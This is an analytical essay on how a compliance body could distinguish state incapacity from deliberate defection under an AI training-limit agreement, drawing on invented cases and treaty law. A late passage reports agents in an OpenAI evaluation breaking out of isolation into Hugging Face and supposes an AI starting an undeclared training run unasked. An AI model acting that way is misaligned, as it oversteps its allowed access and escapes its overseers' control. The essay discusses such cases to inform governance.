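# Telling Incapacity from Deliberate Defection When States Break an AI Agreement

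## Two ways a state could break an AI agreement

A state could break an agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through incapacity or deliberate defection. *Incapacity* is a failure to comply because the state lacks the law, information, staff, technology or control over territory that compliance needs. *Deliberate defection* is a failure to comply that the state's leadership has chosen even though the state could comply. Both have occurred under agreements on climate, the ozone layer, chemical weapons and money laundering, and both would probably occur under an AI agreement. A *compliance body*, meaning the committee, council or secretariat that an agreement charges with examining suspected noncompliance, would have to tell one from the other.

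Hostland and Northland are two invented states that have joined an agreement. Its main rule is that nobody may carry out a very large AI training run on a member's territory unless that member has first declared it to the compliance body.

Hostland is a small state with two foreign-owned data centers near its capital, which rent computing to customers anywhere in the world. One customer, acting through two shell companies, rents half of what it needs from each data center and trains a model well above the agreed limit. Nobody declares the run. Hostland has no law requiring data centers to check who their customers are, and three officials in one ministry administer the whole agreement. The officials first hear of the run when the compliance body writes to ask about it.

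Northland is a major power with its own AI laboratories and a large technical civil service. With its ministers' approval, the government builds a computing facility inside a military site, leaves the site off the list it gives the compliance body, and trains a model of the same size there.

The compliance body could respond to both breaches with *assistance*, such as money, training, equipment, legal drafting or extra time. This could work in Hostland, where a customer-identification law and a dozen inspectors would close most of the gap. But Northland already has the lawyers and engineers, and extra time would let it finish the model. The body could instead respond to both with *pressure*, meaning penalties that range from public listing and loss of treaty rights to sanctions. Northland's leaders can end their run with an order, so enough pressure might persuade them to do it. Hostland's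 leaders would give the same order but don't know whom to give it to, and sanctions would drain the budget needed for inspectors. The body therefore needs to know which case it faces before it chooses a response, though at first it may have little evidence beyond a large electricity bill and a missing declaration.

### What the rule counts

Current AI models consist mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. A *training run* is the computation that sets or changes those parameters. *Compute* is the computing work used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

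The compute of a run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each chip can do per second at full speed, the fraction of full speed the chips reach in practice, and the number of seconds they run. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. An *H100-equivalent* is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. Suppose Hostland's customer rents 30,000 H100-equivalents for 120 days (10.4 million seconds) and runs them at 40% of full speed. The run's compute is then 30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10.4 million, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

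A *compute threshold* is the amount of compute above which a training run triggers a duty under the agreement to declare it, monitor it or refrain from it. The invented agreement sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which both runs exceed. Domestic and regional laws already use such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate a run's compute before it starts, and inspectors can look for the chips and power supply. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers get the same abilities from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

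Cloud rental makes the counting harder. Customers use a cloud company's chips over a network, often from another country. The company can see how many chips a customer has, for how long, and how much power they draw. It does not ordinarily see what they are calculating, and a customer serving an existing model to millions of users can fill as many chips as one training a new model. Hostland's customer has also split its order between two companies' data centers. Each data center has rented out 15,000 chips, which gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under the threshold, so neither company would recognise its share as a declarable run. Finding the breach would require tracing both accounts to one customer, and Hostland has given nobody the legal power to request that information.

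A *declared facility* is a data center that a state has reported to the compliance body, typically with its location, owner and number of chips, so that inspectors know where to look. Hostland has declared both of its data centers, but the customer has hidden the run inside them. Northland has hidden both the run and the building that houses it. Its failure to declare the building is evidence against Northland but would not be conclusive on its own, because a weak state can also fail to list a site that a private company built without telling it.

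### The state's own conduct and the conduct of others

Agreements put two different duties on states. The first covers the state's own conduct. Northland only had to refrain from training the model, which took no inspectors or new statute. When a government breaks this kind of duty, a plea of incapacity is hard to believe unless an agency acted without the leadership's knowledge. The second duty is to control private actors. Hostland has to get companies and their customers to behave in a certain way. A state can try hard to do this and still fail, because it needs a law, a register, people who can read the register, and the power to enter a building.

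Drafters can write the duty to control private actors as a duty to achieve a result (no undeclared run shall happen) or as a duty to make an effort. The duty to make an effort is called *due diligence*, and it legally requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm by actors under its jurisdiction. The invented rule demands a result, so Hostland is in breach however little it could have done to prevent the run. Under a due-diligence rule, Hostland might not be in breach, depending on the legal tests of inability.

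Computer security already has an example of a duty to control others. In 2015 a United Nations expert group produced 11 voluntary norms for states. One of them, as The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts, is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts by computer. Because of the word "knowingly", such a norm would cover a Northland that sheltered a private hacker, but not Hostland, which did not know, or a government that had taken care not to find out.

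The lack of a law also doesn't prove that a state is unable to pass one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets AI developers give the US government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order is voluntary and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). If the United States joined an agreement like the invented one, it would probably need new legislation before it could compel a company to declare a run. Hostland has the same gap in its laws, but few people would explain the two gaps in the same way.

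Very few states could play Northland's part at the frontier. The first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, puts the United States at roughly 75% and China at 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, leaving about a tenth for all other countries together. Hostland seems more realistic, because renting computing power across borders is already a large business. Miller (2026), in *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق*, writes that Chinese companies depend on overseas data centers full of Nvidia chips and on smuggled chips, and that these two routes may supply half or more of China's computing capacity. This is a loose estimate in a newspaper column, but even half of it would be a lot of rented computing.

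Washington has responded by going around the host governments. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* adds that it also restricts remote access. The rule is one country's export control aimed at a rival's companies, and the hosts have promised nothing under it. Still, it shows that putting the burden on the chip seller is one way to deal with a Hostland, because the host's three officials then matter less.

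### What states have agreed by late 2026

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", endorsed by 22 political leaders. It urges UN members to consider founding an international body that would write common standards, make verification possible and convene governments when a model's abilities pass an agreed level. Such a level would measure what a model can do, which is much harder to check before training than a compute threshold. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call is not binding and sets no figures, and the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories.

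The call also includes a request that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This is directly relevant to incapacity, and many governments seem to want it. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

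The US government opposes global control. Trump told the United Nations that Washington would resist any "globalist scheme of control", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. China did not sign the September call either, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a consensus-based global framework with an important role for the UN. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the climate convention. The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI* reports all four positions. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it.

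The two powers have gone a little further between themselves. At their White House meeting in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for each country to alert the other to serious AI incidents. They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's commerce ministry had already announced a first AI dialogue within the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

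It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public statement on who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers Bessent's account of the trip and mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may think the summit served the same purpose.

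Bessent did announce an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how compliance would be monitored, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major. With terms this loose, the two sides in a dispute over a suspected breach would be unable to agree on what their leaders had promised, let alone why one of them had broken the promise.

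The most detailed text of the autumn came from France. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants, including national leaders, company heads and researchers, and the meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In it, governments, developers and researchers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) also lists promises of a public repository of non-sensitive test results, early warning of serious incidents, and secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks to governments. Developers promise ways to shut their systems down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

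The list of states is shorter and less certain. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories and Japan only as a participant in the meeting, but Global News lists Japan as an endorser. Bessent joined the talks, but the United States is on neither list.

The Paris Call is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content but that it would never work without regulators and people to follow it up. Companies also made many of its promises themselves, so if a developer fails to build its shutdown mechanism, no state has broken a commitment. The question of incapacity or defection arises only once a government has accepted a duty to make the developer comply.

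As the press and the governments have described them, none of these instruments imposes such a duty over training, caps the size of a training run, or requires a state to declare one. A binding international limit on training appears to remain a proposal, found in draft agreements and opinion pieces. One such piece, in The Indian Express, calls for inspections modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, based on compute monitoring and limited to the most capable systems. So there is no record yet of how states break such a limit, and the available evidence comes from agreements on other subjects.

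## What it means for a state to be unable or unwilling

Most governments that break an AI agreement would probably fall between Hostland and Northland, with perhaps half the staff they need and little will to use them. A compliance body would have to examine a state's ability and its will separately, and it would have no ready source for either.

### The parts of ability

To control AI training on its territory, a state needs the legal authority to demand a data center's customer records, enter the building and order a training run to stop. Its officials also need information, because they can't act on a run they don't know about. They need staff who can read a log of chip use and technology to check that the log is genuine. The government must also control its territory and the firms in it. It lacks that control if rebels hold the region where the data center stands, or if the operator keeps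 its records with a parent company abroad and ignores the government's requests.

Strength in one part rarely makes up for a lack of another. Hostland could pass an excellent customer-identification law and still miss the next run, because its three officials would have no time to read the records. A general governance score could therefore mislead a compliance body, since a state can collect taxes efficiently and still have nobody who can recognize an AI cluster.

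Ability also depends on when the state is judged and how much spending people think is reasonable. Hostland can't inspect a data center this month, but it could have if it had started hiring two years ago. Almost any government could monitor its data centers if it cut enough funding from other services, such as schools. So "unable" has to mean roughly that the state lacks the means now and could not have acquired them at a cost other members would consider fair. Members will disagree about what is fair, and I doubt any definition could prevent this.

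### Whose will counts

Deliberate defection is a choice by the leadership, meaning the president, prime minister or cabinet who can give orders to the rest of the government. But a ministry can break an agreement without asking them. An industry ministry that wants foreign investment might leave a new site off the declaration. A regulator's staff might go easy on a company that they hope will employ them later. In both cases someone in the government is unwilling to comply, but the leadership may not know.

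A compliance body could learn a lot by writing to the leadership and watching how it reacts. If the cabinet orders the ministry to correct the declaration and the ministry obeys, the leadership was willing all along. If the ministry ignores the order, the leadership can't control its own officials, which is a form of incapacity. If the cabinet reads the letter and does nothing for six months, it has probably adopted the ministry's choice.

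Many leaders would have no settled intention to comply or defect. A small state's cabinet, for example, may not have discussed the agreement since signing it. It seems most useful to call a leadership willing if it would comply once it understood the duty and had affordable means to fulfill it. The drawback is that nobody can observe willingness directly until someone has explained the duty and supplied the means.

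### The four combinations

| | Willing | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | The state normally complies. A breach comes from an accident, a late law or a different reading of the rule. | Northland hides its facility and trains the model. |
| **Unable** | Hostland lacks the law and staff to find the run, and would stop it if it could. | A state has no inspectors, and its leaders would keep them at their desks if it had. |

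A state can be both unable and unwilling. Suppose Hostland's president owns shares in one of the two data centers. The three officials still can't find the run, and even if they could, the president would tell them not to look. Either fact is enough to produce the breach, so removing only one leaves the breach in place. Other governments might train a dozen inspectors for Hostland and then discover that the president won't let them into the building. Or they might threaten him into ordering an inspection and then discover that nobody in Hostland knows how to carry one out.

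Inability and unwillingness can also cause each other. Leaders who dislike a rule have little reason to hire people to enforce it, and those who have no enforcement staff never have to decide whether to use them. A government can stay in this position for years, and from outside it looks the same as a willing but poor government.

### Disagreement and delay

A state that is able and willing to comply can still end up in breach. Suppose one of its developers trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stops for a month, and then trains the same model with another 6 × 10²⁵. Each stage is below the invented agreement's threshold of 10²⁶, so nobody has to declare anything unless the two stages count as a single run, in which case the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the state has broken the rule. The usual definition of a training run doesn't settle the matter, because both stages change the model's parameters.

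A government that honestly believes it carried out two runs would probably have said so before anyone accused it, and would accept the same count from a rival. It deserves more suspicion if it first raises the ambiguity after inspectors have found the run. The compliance body could start by ruling on what the words mean, and consider whether the state is unable or unwilling to comply only if it then carries on as before. This would be fairer to the state, but it would also let every member breach the agreement once without penalty for each gap in the drafting.

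Delay is harder to classify, because weak states and unwilling states are both late. A government with a bill before parliament, a budget and a starting date is in a different position from one that has promised a bill at four annual meetings. Even an innocent delay matters a good deal with AI. Hostland's customer needed 120 days for its run, so a law that arrives a year late leaves time for three such runs in a row.

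### Breaches by the state itself

International lawyers can usually establish that a state has broken a treaty without proving why. They need to show that the conduct was the state's own and that it breached an obligation. Intent matters only if the obligation includes it, as the ban on genocide does. A military unit is an organ of the state, so even without the minutes of the cabinet meeting, a compliance body could establish a breach by showing that Northland's unit trained the model and that nobody declared the run.

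The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Hostland's missing statute therefore explains its breach but doesn't excuse it. A constitution that stopped the government from searching private data centers wouldn't excuse a breach either.

*Force majeure* is the excuse closest to true incapacity. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) apply it to an irresistible force or unforeseen event that is beyond the state's control and makes performance "materially impossible". A state can't rely on it if its own conduct helped cause the situation or it had assumed the risk. An earthquake that destroyed Hostland's registry the week before a declaration was due might qualify. Having only three staff would not qualify, because the government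 knew about the shortage when it signed, and the shortage made compliance difficult but not impossible.

Hostland and Northland would thus both be responsible, which doesn't help the compliance body choose a response. A due-diligence rule comes closer to the diagnosis the body needs, because anyone applying it has to find out what the state could have done.

### Due diligence and the means a state had

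The leading case on this is Bosnia's genocide suit against Serbia in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces massacred Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. The neighbouring Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, whose legal successor is Serbia, had funded these forces and paid some of their officers.

In Bosnia v. Serbia (2007), the ICJ declined to treat the massacres as Serbia's own act. According to the court's summary of the judgment, Bosnia had to prove that Belgrade gave instructions for the particular operation or had "effective control" over it, and general support for the Bosnian Serb army was not enough. The judges also rejected complicity, because nobody had conclusively shown that Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men when the army's commanders made it. But they held that Serbia had broken a separate duty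 to prevent genocide.

The duty to prevent was one of due diligence, so Serbia had to use "all means reasonably available". The means available to a state depend on its capacity to influence the people responsible, which varies with its distance from them, its political and other links to them, and the limits international law puts on its actions. The duty begins when the state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. A state cannot defend itself by showing that the available means would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded.

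The ICJ did not believe Belgrade's claim that it had been powerless. A European Union negotiator, Carl Bildt, had told President Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern on 14 July, and Belgrade's links with the Bosnian Serb army were still very close. An American general, Wesley Clark, later testified that Milošević had told him of warning the Bosnian Serb commander, who "didn't listen"; Milošević denied saying this. The court found no evidence that Belgrade had taken any initiative to prevent the massacre. Bosnia had to prove only that Belgrade had means to act and "manifestly refrained from using them", not that Belgrade could certainly have stopped the killing.

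Under a similar rule for AI, a compliance body could find against a government without proving that an inspection would have caught the run. It could also hold responsible a government that had deliberately avoided learning about the run, which a rule about "knowingly" allowing harm would miss. Because the court considered influence as well as territory, the home state of a foreign cloud company might have a duty too. The owners' governments may well have more influence over Hostland's two data centers than Hostland does.

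The judges said they were interpreting the Genocide Convention, not laying down a rule for every treaty. Still, in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ used the same formula for the general duty to prevent significant environmental harm. It added that a diligent state has a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and is vigilant enough to make the system work. The court expects states to use readily available technology when it can address a risk. A state has to do more as the harm becomes more probable and more serious.

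The climate opinion also deals with incapacity. If a state lacks the capacity to obtain scientific information and act on it properly, including because it lacks resources, its failure to take preventive measures "may not constitute a lack of due diligence". The ICJ treats capability as a key factor in setting the standard, and says the standard depends on each state's circumstances, not merely on whether it is classed as developed or developing. A state's duty grows with its capacity, but limited means can't justify "undue delay or a general exemption". Hostland could argue that it was unable to trace the shell companies, but it would have a harder time explaining why it had not drafted a law after several years as a member.

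### Whether weak states owe the same standard

A much smaller dispute raised the question in circumstances closer to Hostland's. In 2008 Nauru and Tonga each proposed to sponsor a company that wanted to explore for minerals on the international seabed. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Nauru had fewer than 10,000 people and a gross domestic product of $34 million. Its government worried that any damage the company caused could cost more than the country could pay. In 2010 it asked for a legal opinion on how far a sponsoring state is liable.

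In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) said that a sponsoring state must "deploy adequate means" and make its best possible efforts to ensure that the company obeys the rules. According to the ITLOS press release, a company's breach does not in itself make the sponsor liable. The state is not liable if it has adopted laws and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance.

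The chamber held that these general responsibilities apply equally to developing and developed states. It reasoned that if poor sponsors had lighter duties, companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries in those states to escape stricter controls, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. The same could happen with computing. A developer who wants to avoid declaring a run would look for the country with the fewest duties, and a lower standard for Hostland would make it an obvious choice.

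The ITLOS chamber did allow for some differences between states. The duty to take precautions under scientific uncertainty may be stricter for developed states, and how strict it is depends on a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. The chamber also said that developing states should receive necessary assistance, including training.

The seabed and climate opinions are not fully consistent, although by 2024 ITLOS had itself moved toward the later view. The ICJ quotes it as requiring a state with greater capabilities and sufficient resources "to do more" to protect the sea. One way to reconcile the opinions for AI would be to set a common minimum for every host, such as a customer-identification law and someone to enforce it, and add duties that grow with a state's means. The minimum could arguably be strict because hosting, unlike emitting greenhouse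 gases, is voluntary. No country has to accept a data center with 15,000 AI chips, just as Nauru did not have to sponsor a mining company. Small states could fairly reply that a strict minimum would keep them out of a profitable industry unless someone helped them meet it.

The seabed and genocide rulings both make a state's responsibility depend on harm occurring, which drafters of an AI agreement should probably avoid. A sponsoring state is liable under the seabed rules only if its own failure caused damage, and a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. An undeclared training run might cause no visible damage for years, so a compliance body would want to act on the missing law or the undeclared run itself.

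### The tests in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), comes closest to writing the distinction into law. According to an ICC policy paper, states have the first responsibility and right to prosecute international crimes. The ICC can step in only where a state fails to do so, including where it is "unwilling or unable" to carry out genuine proceedings.

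Article 17 of the Rome Statute gives three signs that a state is unwilling. The state may have held proceedings to shield the suspect from criminal responsibility, delayed them without justification, or held proceedings that lacked independence or impartiality. The last two count only if they are inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. To find a state unable, the judges consider whether its judicial system has totally or substantially collapsed or is unavailable, so that the state can't obtain the accused or the necessary evidence or, more broadly, is "otherwise unable to carry out its proceedings" (full text reproduced in Diane Bernard's commentary).

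A treaty body could borrow the signs judges use to identify unwillingness, with little change. Judges infer a government's intentions from how it handles a case, so they don't need a confession. Suppose Northland promised to investigate the undeclared run itself. The body could ask whether the investigators reported to the ministry that owned the facility, or whether they delayed their visit until technicians had wiped the machines. Delay would count as evidence only if the circumstances didn't explain it. That limit is sensible because a state with only three officials may be slow for lack of staff.

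The inability test would need more work. Hostland's courts and police function normally, so neither has collapsed. *Physical and legal inability under Article 17(3) of the Rome Statute* usefully refines the test by tying collapse to physical causes and unavailability to legal ones. Hostland's missing law fits the legal category better. The test also requires that the condition of the judicial system be what prevents the state from acting, and this requirement is worth keeping. For example, a war in one province would not explain a failure to inspect a data center in the peaceful capital.

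The larger difference is that the ICC can take over a case, while a treaty body can't take over a country's data-center regulator. The ICC can do this whether judges find the state unwilling or unable, so confusing the two does limited harm. A treaty body would have to persuade or help the government to do the work, so the same mistake would matter much more.

### Hard cases

A state that joined the agreement five years ago and never funded a regulator is unable to inspect anything today. Force majeure would not excuse it, since its own conduct caused the gap, and under the climate opinion a state must build a national system. Whether it was unwilling depends on what it could have afforded. If the government paid companies to build data centers but spent nothing on inspectors, the choice looks deliberate, and the better term is *deliberate laxity*, which means choosing not to enforce a rule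 or build the means to enforce it. If it had no money for clean water either, incapacity seems the right term. In both cases, the state would need time to hire inspectors even if its leaders changed their minds today.

A captured regulator has the legal authority and staff to do its job but serves the company it oversees. International law treats the regulator's conduct as the state's own, so the country's leaders can't escape responsibility by blaming the agency. Observers can't tell whether the leaders are willing to comply until the leaders learn of the problem. They can then replace the agency's director, unless the company is too important to offend. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, the 15,000 chips that Hostland's customer rented in each data center would cost $375 million, more than the $320 million that ASIL gives as Tonga's gross domestic product. A government facing a company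 of that size may have all the legal powers it needs and still lack practical control.

A major power that says it can't control its own laboratories has a weaker claim. Suppose a private company had trained Northland's undeclared model, and ministers said they had no way to stop it. Northland has courts and police, and probably buys the company's services. By the reasoning in Bosnia v. Serbia, ministers who used none of this influence could not simply plead that they were powerless. They might really lack information, because the company's engineers understand the training run far better than any official does. The legislature might also refuse to pass a law that the president wants. The law would still treat this as one state failing to act. For the diagnosis, it seems closer to unwillingness, since people with the power to make Northland comply have declined to use it. But pressure on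 the president alone would not reach the legislators who refused.

An AI system that acts outside the scope its developer authorized may breach the agreement without anyone having chosen to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that in July supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A future system might rent chips and start an undeclared training run without anyone asking it to. The law of state responsibility concerns what people do or fail to do, so a compliance body would look for whoever gave the system network access and a means of payment. If they worked in a government laboratory, the failure would be the state's own. The body would ask what precautions the government had required if they worked for a private company. After a well-known incident of the same kind, a government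 would find it harder to call the event unforeseeable.

The leadership's response once it found out would show whether it was willing to comply. If Northland's ministers learned of such a run on day 20 and let it continue to day 120 because they wanted the model, the last hundred days of the run would be a deliberate violation.

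## Why assistance answers inability and pressure answers unwillingness

Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about why states break treaties and what makes them stop. The *management school* thinks that states seldom break treaties on purpose, and it recommends helping them comply. The *enforcement school* thinks that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them, and that more demanding treaties need penalties. Much of the disagreement is about how many states resemble Hostland and how many resemble Northland, and less of it is about what to do with each.

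### The case for managing breaches

The management argument in Chayes and Chayes's *On Compliance* (1993) starts from the premise that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They admit that this is an assumption, because nobody could test it. It isn't clear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they give three reasons to find the assumption plausible. Governments have too little time to keep recalculating whether each rule serves their interests, so officials follow a treaty by routine once it is in force. States don't have to join a treaty that doesn't suit them, and they spend years negotiating the text to fit their interests. States also accept that treaties bind them, or their foreign ministries would hardly take so much trouble over the wording.

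If states tend to comply, most breaches need an explanation other than a decision to cheat. Chayes and Chayes offer three: unclear treaty language, limited capability, and the time that social and economic changes take. They treat these as defenses a state can raise in good faith.

Capability matters most for telling Hostland from Northland, and a lack of it mainly affects whether states can meet duties to control private actors. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur emissions by 30% means changing how power companies and drivers behave. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required members to report how much of these chemicals they used. Four years later, only about half had fully done so. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't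 report without technical help. Rich countries also have gaps in their control of private actors. Iraq's secret nuclear program bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control such exports were presumably highest.

The next premise is that sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. It follows that each cause of noncompliance should get its own remedy: better ways to settle disputes where the agreement's language is unclear, and technical and financial assistance where the state lacks capacity. Openness about what each state is doing should gradually bring national policy into line with the agreement.

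The last step is the most useful for a compliance body. A state under suspicion has to give reasons, and other governments can examine them and remove each obstacle it cites. States with real difficulties should then comply. A state that still refuses has no excuses left and must either conform or openly break its word. Chayes and Chayes give the example of a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one stood about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but after several years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

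At Krasnoyarsk, however, Washington combined persuasion with pressure by linking the dispute to progress on future arms agreements. After years of fruitless appeals, Japan accepted a temporary ban on whaling only when the United States threatened trade sanctions. Chayes and Chayes report both facts, and they keep coercion available for egregious cases. They would presumably allow pressure on Northland, but they expect few cases like it.

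They also think a treaty can survive a fair amount of noncompliance, much as traffic police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. Such tolerance seems less safe for AI training. If the agreement exists because a single very large run could be dangerous, 95% compliance might not be acceptable.

### The objection that states promise what is easy

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance is poor evidence that penalties are unnecessary. They accept that states usually comply and that penalties are rare, but think both may result from which treaties states choose to sign.

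Their analogy is a school-board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and at fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments avoid negotiating agreements they expect members to break, so a good compliance record may only mean the agreements were easy to keep.

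The counterpart of musical difficulty is an agreement's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues show why depth matters with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. In their account, a penalty deters a violation if the violator would lose at least as much from the penalty as it would gain from the violation, whether or not the penalty matches the harm to other states.

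They find many historical examples of shallow cooperation. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where an agreement demanded real sacrifice, governments cheated on purpose. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, yet the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. Technical assistance would have been pointless because both navies already knew how to build smaller ships.

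Fishing is more like the data center problem, because governments have to control private boats. Members of eleven international fisheries commissions often failed to enforce the catch rules. Many of the main violators were developed states that, according to Downs and colleagues, could have monitored their boats if it had suited them, although the expense of monitoring could make their failure look like incapacity. These states saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen when other countries would probably ignore the rules. A government might fail to inspect its data centers for the same reason. Training its inspectors would then achieve little until it had some assurance that other governments were inspecting too.

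This reply is weakest on the large arms cuts around the end of the Cold War. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty cut warheads by about 40%. Neither treaty had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues discount these cases because the Soviet system was disappearing, which makes its earlier arms production a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. They may well be right, but the same argument could dismiss almost any counterexample, because measuring a treaty's depth always requires estimating what would have happened without it.

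Depth can also differ between members of one agreement. A limit on training is deep for Northland, which has to give up a model it badly wants. Hostland has no AI program, so the same limit requires little sacrifice from it but a lot of administration. Each school could therefore be right about different members. Even if every government that joined the voluntary Paris Call kept its promises, this would be weak evidence that they would obey a binding limit on training.

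### Testing whether capacity improves compliance

If breaches mostly come from incapacity, states with more capacity should comply more often. The enforcement school argues that states do roughly what they would have done anyway and meet the targets that happen to be easy, so it expects capacity to make no difference.

One statistical study used two-stage regression models to examine whether inability, and not just unwillingness, explains why governments fall short of their commitments under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty whose protections include fair trials and freedom from torture. The dimension of capacity that stood out was bureaucratic effectiveness. States with more effective bureaucracies complied better with the covenant's provisions on civil and political rights and on *physical integrity rights*, which protect people from abuses such as torture.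 This supports the management school. A plausible mechanism is that a minister can forbid torture but still need officials to supervise every police station. However, it's hard to rule out that countries with good bureaucracies also tend to have leaders who care more about rights.

*Does capacity increase compliance?* (Kokkvoll Tveit, 2020) found the opposite for air pollution. It examined five protocols to a convention on air pollution that crosses European borders. The data cover 176 national emission targets across 31 states and three decades. Each target has a number and a deadline, so compliance can be measured. Germany, for instance, emitted 23.4% more nitrogen oxides in 2010 than it had promised, which gives it a score of −0.234 on that target.

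The regressions compare these scores with two measures of capacity, income per person and a World Bank index of government effectiveness that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. They also control for how large a cut each target required, which partly answers the objection that high compliance may only reflect easy targets. In the simplest model, one more point of government effectiveness, roughly the gap between Portugal and Finland, lowered the expected compliance score by 0.108, which means the more capable government would miss its target by about 11 percentage points more. The effect of capacity was negative in all twelve main models, though statistically insignificant in one and only marginally significant in two others.

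Two years earlier, the same researcher had tested all three of the management school's explanations on the newest of the five protocols, signed at Gothenburg in 1999. The protocol set limits for 2010 on sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds. Its text was clear, no members disagreed about its meaning, and they had enough time. Unexpected developments accounted for only a small part of the missed targets, and the regressions showed no positive effect of capacity.

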